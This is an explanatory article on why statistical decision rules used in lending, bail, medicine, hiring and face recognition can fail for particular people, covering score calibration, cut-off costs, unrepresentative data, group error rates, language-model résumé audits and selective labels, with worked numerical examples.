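# How decision rules learned from data fail when they are applied to people

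## What is a decision rule learned from data, and what must hold for it to work?

A decision rule learned from data is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into a score, with a cut-off that turns the score into a decision or recommendation. Its makers give a computer records of past cases whose results are known, and the computer finds the formula that would have best predicted those results. Banks use such rules to grant or refuse loans, courts to advise judges on release before trial, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and welfare agencies to decide which families to investigate.

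People can also make these decisions with rules they write themselves or by relying on officials' judgment. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses college admissions to show the difference. A college that admits everyone with a high enough test score and one activity outside class applies a hand-written rule. If it trains a model on its admissions officers' past choices, it copies their judgment, including its faults. If it uses a record of outcomes to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, it is doing what the paper calls "predictive optimization". This approach is attractive because the college only has to choose an outcome to predict. The criteria and their weights then come from the data, which looks more objective than a committee's opinion.

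### How past cases become a score

The method is older than computers. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts how the sociologist Ernest Burgess built a parole score for Illinois in 1928. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, marked each as favourable or not, and counted the favourable ones. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his score, using a cut-off of ten, with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The score's predictions of success on parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the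 score classified every man.

Burgess gave every fact the same weight, but a modern developer uses a computer to choose the weights. The developer assembles past cases, each with its features (the recorded facts, such as income, debts and missed payments) and its target (the recorded outcome to predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted). The computer then looks for the weights that minimize the average error over these cases.

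A short derivation, which follows Recht, shows what that produces. Let *p* be the predicted probability of default, let the outcome be 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and let the error be the squared difference between the two. Take all past borrowers with identical features, and suppose that a share *q* of them defaulted. Their average error is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The slope of this expression in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the error is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 8 of 100 borrowers with a certain set of features defaulted, the best score for the next such borrower is 8%. In practice few people share every feature, so the formula also uses data from people with similar features, on the assumption that similar people have similar rates. The score is still a past rate among people whose records look alike.

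### How a score becomes a decision

The cut-off comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that a lender gains 100 on a repaid loan, loses 900 on a default, and neither gains nor loses when it refuses. With a default risk of *p*, its expected gain from lending is

100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1,000*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 0.10. The lender should therefore lend when the default risk is under 10%. At a risk of 8% it earns 20 per loan on average, and at 12% it loses 20. For any gain *G* and loss *L* the cut-off is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

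This is a case of the principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that, given the probabilities, one should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Software usually defaults to a cut-off of 50% instead. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably not the best cut-off for the task. The guide uses German credit data in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. Those costs imply a cut-off of one in six, or about 17%, for the probability that a borrower is bad.

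This calculation counts the lender's costs but not the applicant's loss from a wrongful refusal. Designers who do count that loss usually treat it as equal for everyone. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, object that refusing someone a loan for education does a different kind of harm from refusing a similar sum for a holiday home.

A person or a program then has to act on the result. Upstart, an American lender, claims that software alone makes more than 75% of its loan decisions, according to Wang and colleagues. In a bail hearing, the judge sees the score and decides. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses separate notation for the score, the decision and the outcome because most real decisions combine the score with human judgment.

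### What the usual measures leave out

AUC, calibration and positive predictive value describe different aspects of a score's performance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports all three for ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

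AUC is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, but no woman would then reach a 10% cut-off. A lender whose model has an excellent AUC can likewise set its 10% cut-off in the wrong place.

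A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, since there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities added up to. A calibrated model can still fail to separate people by risk. If a model gave each of these women the same 49% risk, it would match the overall rate but would not help in choosing an operation for any of them. A model can also be calibrated over a whole population but not within its subgroups. Among people with a score of 20%, half may belong to a subgroup with a true rate of 10% and half to one with a true rate of 30%.

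Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 (72%) had a malignant tumour. For Burgess's parole score the figure was 51%, so about half of the men marked as bad risks kept their parole. The measure doesn't count people with the outcome whom the rule failed to flag, in this case 20 women with malignant tumours. It also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome. If ADNEX flagged the same proportions of malignant and benign tumours in a population where only 5% were malignant, its positive predictive value would drop to about 12%.

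None of these figures accounts for how much harm the mistakes do. Van Calster and colleagues recommend also measuring net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of error by how bad the cut-off implies each one is. A 10% cut-off for advanced surgery implies that missing one needed operation is as bad as performing nine unnecessary ones, the same ratio as in the lending example. Compared with advanced surgery for everybody, using ADNEX spared 296 women an operation they did not need and missed 20 who did need it. At that ratio, sparing the 296 is worth about as much as providing 33 needed operations, so the net gain is equivalent to about 13 needed operations among 894 women. A reader who saw only the AUC of 0.91 might have expected a larger gain.

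### Why a good average guarantees nothing for one person

Every measure above is an average over many people, and so is the error that the computer minimises. Learned rules do well on average. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical formulas predict human behaviour at least as accurately as clinicians do, and later evidence supports him. Recht cites a review of 136 such comparisons in which formulas did clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in under 6%. He considers the question almost settled once both sides agree to judge predictions by their average accuracy, because the past rate among similar people is then the best available guess.

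Meehl himself gave the standard example of what such a guess can miss. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, but a rule learned from data that don't record broken legs still gives 90%.

A rule can also be accurate overall and still fail everyone in a group. If it is right about 950 of 1,000 applicants, its accuracy is 95% whether the 50 errors fall at random or on the only 50 applicants who share some trait. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, add that nobody can list the exceptions in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule for them. Human decision-makers have blind spots too, and more of them on Meehl's evidence, but Cen and Raghavan find learned rules distinctive because they repeat the same errors wherever they are used. A candidate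 whom one employer misjudges may appeal to the next, whereas employers who share a hiring algorithm can all turn away the same person.

### The conditions

A lender who acts on an 8% score applies a rate from old records to a new person for a particular purpose. Seven things must be true for this to work.

1. The past cases represent the people whom the rule will score. A medical condition that appears once in a large dataset has almost no influence on a formula that minimises average error.
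2. The records contain outcomes for all kinds of people. A bank learns about repayment only from applicants to whom it lent, and a court learns about re-arrest before trial only from defendants whom it released.
3. The target measures the goal. Courts care about crime, but what the police record is arrests.
4. The inputs stay honest, meaning that people do not change their features to get a better score while the outcome stays as it was. COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, includes a question on whether some people "must be treated roughly". A defendant can easily guess which answer helps.
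5. The features carry enough signal to separate people who will have the outcome from people who will not. Some error remains even for the best possible rule on the given features.
6. The setting stays the same. In a recession, borrowers with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often.
7. Acting on the score does good. A higher interest rate for risky borrowers can itself make repayment less likely.

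Developers normally test a rule on past cases that they kept out of the fitting. This shows whether the features carry enough signal and whether the formula works only on the cases used to fit it. It is a poor check on the other conditions, because the test cases come from the same records, which lack the same applicants and use the same stand-in for the goal. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish this kind of test from external validation, which uses people from another place, period or setting. External validation can reveal an unrepresentative sample or a changed setting, but it cannot show that arrests are a fair measure of crime or that detention was the right response to a high score.

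Meeting the seven conditions also doesn't make a rule acceptable. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sets three minimum requirements for justified use: validity (the system predicts what it purports to predict), reliability (it continues to do so over time and in changed circumstances) and alignment with the values of the people concerned. Most of the seven conditions concern validity and reliability. A rule could meet all seven and still serve a goal that the people subject to it reject, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that people who oppose a goal will not be reconciled to it by predictions, however accurate.

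### How three works divide the failures

Researchers classify these failures differently depending on what they want to explain. Cen and Raghavan, who argue for a right to be treated as a possible exception, name four reasons a rule can misfit particular people. Wang and colleagues, who want developers to bear the burden of justifying their systems, follow the steps of building and using a system and find seven flaws. Liu and colleagues sort problems by whether they arise in design, evaluation or implementation.

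| Condition | Cen and Raghavan | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data represent the people scored | Sampling bias | Distribution shifts | Evaluation |
| Outcomes recorded for all kinds of people | None | Distribution shifts | Evaluation |
| Target measures the goal | None | Target-construct mismatch | Design, evaluation |
| Inputs stay honest | None | Goodhart's law | Design |
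| Features carry enough signal | Partial observability | Limits to prediction | Design |
| Setting stays the same | Distribution shift | Distribution shifts | Design, evaluation |
| Acting on the score does good | None | Intervention vs. prediction | All stages |
| Outside the list | Model capacity | Disparate performance; lack of contestability | Institutional context |

The entries in the bottom row are of different kinds. Model capacity is a fault in the formula. A straight line cannot follow a curved relationship, for example, and a more flexible formula can fix that without better data. Disparate performance means unequal error rates between groups. Some of this inequality is unavoidable, because a calibrated rule cannot in general give equal false positive rates to groups with different base rates. Lack of contestability means that people cannot effectively challenge a wrong decision.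 Institutional context includes cases where the quality of a prediction hardly matters because nobody uses it. In a pilot scheme for jobseekers described by Liu and colleagues, caseworkers largely ignored the tool's recommendations. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), which is about public agencies, likewise lists competing objectives and the human decision-maker alongside three problems with data.

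Wang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidate systems, and chose eight with serious consequences and wide use to examine for all seven flaws. They report concrete or partial evidence of the flaw in each of the 56 combinations, where "partial" includes findings about a similar system and the researchers' own reasoning. Their review makes a good case that the flaws recur across fields, but it does not measure how often they occur or how much harm each one does. Their category of distribution shifts is also too broad for diagnosis. It includes groups missing from the data, applicants whose outcomes nobody recorded, and places where conditions differ, and a lender would need a different test and remedy for each.

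### Language models that screen people

A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can be used in this scheme in two ways. First, it can extract features from a text such as an application letter or a medical note, and a fitted rule then uses them like any other features. Recht notes that Meehl limited his argument to machine-readable data, and that language models keep expanding what counts as machine-readable because they can process detailed patient records. All seven conditions still apply, and if the model misreads a text, the features will contain errors.

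An employer can also ask the model directly to rate an applicant, without anyone having fitted the score to the recorded outcomes of that employer's own hires. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this is closer to automated judgment, because the model draws on how people write about candidates. Liu and colleagues state that their framework holds whatever technique produces the prediction, including generative AI. The conditions still apply, since applicants can word a résumé to suit the model, and a high rating may have little to do with good work. But the employer cannot use the lender's arithmetic to set a cut-off until someone has compared such ratings with what later happened, because a rating of eight out of ten is not a rate among similar people.

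## How does unrepresentative training data make a rule wrong for some people?

A learned rule can be accurate for most people but wrong for a particular group for three reasons. The group may be missing from the training data or rare in it. The data may include the group but record its members' features less fully or less accurately. Or the features may relate to the outcome differently in that group, so a single rule fitted to everyone averages over the difference. People often call all three problems "biased data", but adding more people from the group reliably helps only with the first.

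### One rule for two groups

Suppose that a hospital's rule consists of one number, the dose of a drug that every patient receives. The best dose is 50 mg for 95% of patients and 70 mg for the other 5%. The computer looks for the dose *d* that minimises the average squared error,

0.95(*d* − 50)² + 0.05(*d* − 70)².

The slope of this expression is 2(*d* − 51), so the computer chooses 51 mg. This dose is 1 mg too high for the majority and 19 mg too low for the minority, so the squared errors are 1 and 361.

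These data are representative, since the minority makes up 5% of both the records and the population. Adding more data in the same proportions would not change the chosen dose, because multiplying both terms by the same number leaves the minimum at 51. If the minority's share of the data is *s*, the chosen dose is 50 + 20*s* and the minority's squared error is 400(1 − *s*)².

| How the developer fits the rule | Dose (mg) | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error | Average over all patients |
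|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority missing from the data | 50 | 0 | 400 | 20 |
| Minority at its true share | 51 | 1 | 361 | 19 |
| Both groups weighted equally | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A separate dose for each group | 50 and 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the missing minority to the training data at its true share reduces the minority's error only from 400 to 361. Weighting the two groups equally reduces it much more but increases the majority's error. Only a rule that can tell the groups apart removes the error for both.

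A rule can treat groups differently only if its features distinguish them. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a computer science department that selects graduate students by undergraduate subject and grades alone. The department may turn away good applicants who studied another subject and then worked in computing, because the rule's features don't include work experience.

### Thin records

Poor records can harm a group even when its members behave like everyone else. The lender from the previous section lends when the risk of default is below 10%. In each of two groups, half of the applicants have a 5% risk and half have a 25% risk. One group has long credit histories, so the model can separate the two halves, and the lender accepts the safer half. The other group's files contain almost no information, so the model can do no better than give everyone in it the average risk of 15%, and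 the lender refuses them all.

The score is calibrated in both groups, and the groups are equally creditworthy, yet half of one group gets loans and nobody in the other does. The lender also gives up an expected gain of 50 on each safe applicant it rejects. Neither reweighting nor a separate model would help, because nothing in a thin file distinguishes a safe applicant from a risky one. Thin files can also help a group. If the two risks were 2% and 12%, the average would be 7% and the lender would accept everyone, including the half on whom it expects to lose money.

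American credit data fit this account. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups. Most of this imprecision came from the information in the credit reports, with thin files the main example, rather than from a poorly fitted formula. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in approval rates, and in how well credit reaches the right borrowers, by about half. This simulated result depends on the model's assumptions about lenders and borrowers, and it leaves the other half of the disparities unexplained.

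### Face recognition by demographic group

Face recognition has the longest record of official testing by group. A program computes a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew attention to the problem by testing three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, described in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. NIST found that the most equitable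 algorithms were also among the most accurate in searches of a police database, so developers did not have to give up accuracy to treat groups alike.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of its tests, traces false negatives and false positives to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on image quality, and a camera that under-exposes dark skin will produce more of them. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, which can happen when the developer's training images include too few people from a group.

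These differences remain in recent software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation of NIST results, gives false match rates for one algorithm at a fixed threshold that should produce about one false match per 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were both born in Poland, 1 in 3,700 for pairs of men the same age born in India, and 1 in 1,550 for those born in Ghana.

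British police search custody photographs in the Police National Database with a program made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program by comparing photographs of 401 people, most of them actors and extras, with about 180,000 custody images balanced by sex and ethnic group. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were among those images and 3,914 for people who were not, so any match in the second group was false.

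| Group | False positives, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.8 | False positives, threshold 0.9 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives, but the program then missed 13% of the Black people and 9% of the White people who were in the database. The 0.8 figures are probably closer to police practice. In *Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Hanson (2026) put the share of true matches found at police settings at 99%, the same as the laboratory's overall result at 0.8.

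Dividing 4.0 by 0.04 gives a false positive rate 100 times as high for Asian people as for White people, but that ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate. The gap is still too large to be due to chance. The test can't establish its cause, because the laboratory measured errors and did not examine Cognitec's training images. A general shortage of Black faces in those images would not explain why the rate for Black women was about 25 times that for Black men.

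A false positive in a face recognition search makes someone in the database a possible suspect. The harm falls on that person, who is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph, and not on the person in the photograph. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

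Newer software does better. The police use a version of Cognitec's software released in 2020, and Cognitec has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the intended replacement on the same photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the replacement found everyone who was in the database and made no false matches.

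A perfect score on good photographs doesn't show which group would have more errors on bad ones. When the laboratory raised the threshold until the new program found only 95% of true matches overall, it found 97.4% for Asian people, 95.2% for White people and 92.5% for Black people. Police images are often worse than the laboratory's. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, inspectors found that users uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

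### Language models that screen applicants

Representative data is harder to define for a language model that screens job applicants. Its developer trained it on many kinds of text and then trained it further to give suitable answers, so there is no sample of past applicants to compare with the people it will rate. Researchers therefore borrow a method from field experiments on employers. They give the model two versions of the same CV that differ only in signs of race or gender, such as the name, and compare its answers.

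Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 6,006 real American job advertisements, asking each time whether to invite the applicant to a telephone interview. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, recommended interviewing applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

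Gao and colleagues suggest that the early model reproduced a pattern in its training text and that developers' later training reversed it. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but they did not test it, and the claim about older models is based only on GPT-3.5.

The gap can change with the question a model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent. The male and female versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions of 300 CVs had the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns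 still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary role, but in only one of four in the senior role.

Two audits from 2025 that Keita and colleagues review also disagree. An and colleagues found that a GPT model scored women higher and Black men lower across about 361,000 CVs. Karvonen and Marks found that once they added realistic context to the prompt, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of another model, or even of the same model with a different prompt.

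These audits measure whether a model treats identical CVs alike, not whether it judges each group accurately. An invented applicant never does the job, so there is no outcome to check the rating against. A model could ignore names completely and still misjudge real applicants from one group more often, for instance because it interprets their qualifications less accurately.

### Testing for the failure and repairing it

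A direct test compares error rates by group on a sample of the people the rule will score. The tester records each person's group and true outcome, applies the rule with the cut-off the organisation will use, and calculates false positives, false negatives and calibration for each group. The sample must include enough people from each group, including combinations such as Black women. The pattern of errors gives a clue to the cause. In the dose example, every minority patient gets 19 mg too little, whereas scores from thin files are right on average but bunched around the group's base rate.

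The tester must also use the system that the organisation will deploy. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that Essex Police said it would set a threshold of at least 0.6 to equalise false positives, but that campaigners found this figure came from tests of a different company's program. Similarity scores from different programs are not comparable. Somebody must also act on the results. In 2022, Home Office tests of the police database found more false positives for women, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before.

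Reweighting is the easiest repair because it needs no new data. But in the dose example, weighting the two groups equally raises the average error over all patients from 19 to 100. It also makes each minority record count 19 times as much as a majority record, so a recording mistake in a minority record has 19 times the effect.

Separate models remove the averaging error but need enough data for each group. Suppose the average best dose is 50 mg for the majority and 52 mg for the minority, and individual patients vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10 mg. With 20 minority patients among 400, an average based on the minority alone has an expected squared error of 10²/20 = 5. The pooled average is about 1.9 mg too low for the minority, but it varies much less from sample to sample, and its expected squared error is only about 3.9. With 100 minority patients among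 2,000, the expected squared error is 1 for the separate average and about 3.7 for the pooled one. If the group averages are 50 and 70 mg, the separate average has the lower error even with a handful of minority patients.

The developer also has to know which groups matter. A separate model for Black people, for example, would still average over the large difference between Black men and Black women in the Cognitec test. Even with the right groups, the organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision and be allowed to use that information. American lenders generally may not use race in a credit score.

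Collecting more data helps most when a group is missing from the training data and the model has features that distinguish that group. The European Union's AI Act will require sufficiently representative training data for high-risk systems, but in the dose example, the squared error for the minority was still 361 with representative data. To assess people with thin credit files, a lender needs more facts about each person, such as a record of rent payments. It also needs to know who repaid, and a lender that has refused nearly everyone with a thin file has few such outcomes to learn from.

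## What if past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded?

When a bank refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. Outcomes are also missing for defendants whom a court jails before trial and candidates whom an employer rejects. Researchers call this problem "selective labels", because the records contain the outcome (the label) only for people who received a certain decision.

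Selective labels would do little harm if past decision-makers had chosen at random among people with the same recorded features. In practice they often used information that was never recorded, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on such data estimates how likely people with given features are to default if a loan officer has already approved them, whereas its users want to know how likely any applicant with those features is to default.

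### One thousand identical applicants

Suppose that 1,000 applicants have identical records. Loan officers interview them all, accept 800 and refuse 200. Of the 800, 64 default, which is 8%. The other 200 would have defaulted at a rate of 40%, because the officers noticed warning signs that nobody wrote down. The true default rate for people with this record is therefore

(64 + 80)/1,000 = 14.4%.

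A rule learned from the bank's data gives each of these applicants a score of 8%. If the bank replaces its officers with this rule and a 10% cut-off, it will lend to all 1,000. With the earlier gain of 100 on a repaid loan and loss of 900 on a default, the officers earned 16,000 on their 800 loans. The extra 200 loans lose 60,000, so the bank loses 44,000 overall.

The usual test on held-out cases doesn't reveal this error. Those cases also come from accepted applicants, so 8% of them default and the score looks perfectly calibrated. If the officers had instead refused people out of prejudice, and only 3% of those refused would have defaulted, the true rate would be 7% and the score would be too high.

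Reweighting does not help here, although it can when a group is rare in the data. A developer could give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, but these applicants all have the same record, so the weighted rate is still 8%. Sometimes there is nobody to weight, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

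De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts where the experts agree. The developer first trains a model to predict the human decision. If the model predicts that people with certain features have almost no chance of being selected, the developer adds them to the training data with the outcome the experts expected. They tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Unless a call worker opens an investigation, the county doesn't learn whether the child later had to leave home. Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because there were few types of call that nearly all workers dismissed. The method helped in a partly simulated version of the data, where confident dismissals were common and were correct by design. However, if the experts share a prejudice, the method records their biased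 expectations as real outcomes.

### What the records show without any assumption

The bank in the example knows that 64 of the 1,000 applicants defaulted. The default rate for everyone would be 6.4% if none of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 26.4% if all of them would have. Without assumptions about the refused applicants, the bank can say only that the rate lies between these bounds. The width of this range, 20 percentage points, equals the share of applicants refused, so more records from the same officers would not narrow it.

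To narrow the range of possible default rates, the bank has to assume something about how refused applicants differ from accepted ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how to make this assumption explicit. The analyst sets lower and upper limits on the difference in default rates between refused and accepted applicants with the same recorded features, then calculates the range of scores and error rates consistent with those limits. If the bank assumes that refused applicants would default at between one and three times the 8% rate of accepted applicants, the overall default rate lies between 8% and 11.2%.

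The analyst can also calculate how high the default rate among refused applicants would have to be to change the decision. In the example, if more than 10% of them would default, each extra loan loses money on average, so lending to everyone earns less than the officers did. Above 18%, lending to everyone loses money overall. The bank can then consider whether its officers are good enough at spotting bad risks for such a gap between refused and approved applicants to be plausible.

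Other data can supply the limits. If a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere, for example, a default on that loan is evidence about the missing outcome. When Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, who counted as a high risk changed considerably with the assumptions. If they had ignored the problem, the bank's benchmark score would also have seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how much unrecorded selection would be enough to remove that difference.

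If two rules differ only in how they treat people whose outcomes are on record, an analyst can tell which makes fewer errors without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a more general result for two groups. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally the groups receive each decision. Their test can show that an existing rule is not the best available trade-off between the two, whatever the missing outcomes were. When it does, they construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They also warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead a regulator, because they omit the people whom the decision affected most.

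### Jailed defendants who appear in court

Bail records can look complete, which hides the problem. A jailed defendant nearly always appears in court because guards bring him there, and the clerk records an appearance. A developer who doesn't account for this will train a model to treat the characteristics of jailed people as signs that a defendant would come to court if released.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Defendants who were denied bail were in jail, and only 0.01% of them failed to appear. Defendants who had not paid their bail were usually in jail too, and 99.3% of those with unpaid or partly paid bail appeared. The study treated all these outcomes as unknown and compared five ways of handling them. The five methods would give the following default rates for the 1,000 loan applicants.

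| Method | What it assumes about people with unknown outcomes | Rate in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | All would have appeared (or repaid) | 6.4% |
| Count detention as failure | None would have appeared (or repaid) | 26.4% |
| Use only observed outcomes | They are a random sample of all cases | 8% |
| Reweight observed outcomes | The records contain everything that influenced the decision | 8% |
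| Copy the outcomes of similar released people | Similar records mean similar behaviour | 8% |

Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method. The predictions depended more on the method than on the type of model. Reweighting gave almost the same predictions as dropping the unknown cases, as it does in the loan example. Accuracy scores could not show which method was right, because the outcomes needed to check the predictions are missing. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the two extreme methods as rough lower and upper bounds, so that a judge could at least see when a defendant's score depends mainly on a guess. They add that a defendant cannot easily challenge an invented failure to appear, since he can't show what he would have done if released.

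### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Because officers and judges differ in how often they say yes, researchers can learn some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank randomly assigned 500 of the 1,000 applicants to each of two officers. The two groups should then contain about the same share of people who would default.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
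| Accepted | 350 | 450 |
| Defaults among the accepted | 12 (3.4%) | 52 (11.6%) |
| Lowest possible rate for all applicants | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Highest possible rate for all applicants | 32.4% | 20.4% |

We can use this table to test for selective labels. If the officers had refused people at random, the default rate would be the same among the people each officer accepted. Instead it rises from 3.4% to 11.6%. Every applicant has the same record, so the officers must be using information that the records lack. The lenient officer's results also narrow the bounds to 10.4% and 20.4%. Leaving chance variation aside, the bank now knows that lending to everyone would lose money.

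The lenient officer made 100 more loans and had 40 more defaults, so the extra borrowers defaulted at a rate of 40%. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) set out when such a ratio gives the exact rate for all applicants. Assignment must be random, and unrecorded facts that affect a person's risk must be unrelated to how much the decision-makers disagree about that person. The example fails the second condition because the officers disagree mostly about risky people, and 40% is well above the highest possible rate of 20.4%. Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong for most uses and also show how to train a model from bounds alone.

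Researchers can use the same differences to compare a learned rule with human judges, using a method called contraction that Lakkaraju and co-authors introduced in 2017. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 90 miss their court date, and a strict judge releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 70 do. The comparison has three steps.

1. The researcher uses the rule to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk.
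2. The researcher removes the 100 with the highest scores, as if the court had jailed them, which leaves 800, as many as the strict judge released.
3. The researcher counts the missed court dates among those 800. If 35 of the 100 removed defendants had missed court, 55 remain, compared with the strict judge's 70.

Every outcome in this comparison is on record because the lenient judge released all the people concerned. But the method can't test the rule on the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. It may also credit the rule with that judge's skill, since the judge, not the rule, chose those 100. Judges differ in accuracy as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives a hypothetical example about findings of negligence. The judge who finds the most people liable correctly finds 95% of the negligent liable and wrongly finds 5% of the careful liable.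 The judge who finds the fewest liable does so for 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful. Treating the first judge as simply a stricter version of the second would lead to the wrong conclusions.

### The New York bail study

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which uses New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm on the outcomes of released defendants, then estimated what would have happened if courts had jailed people in order of predicted risk. In one simulation, courts could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. The researchers also found that the algorithm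 could reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing.

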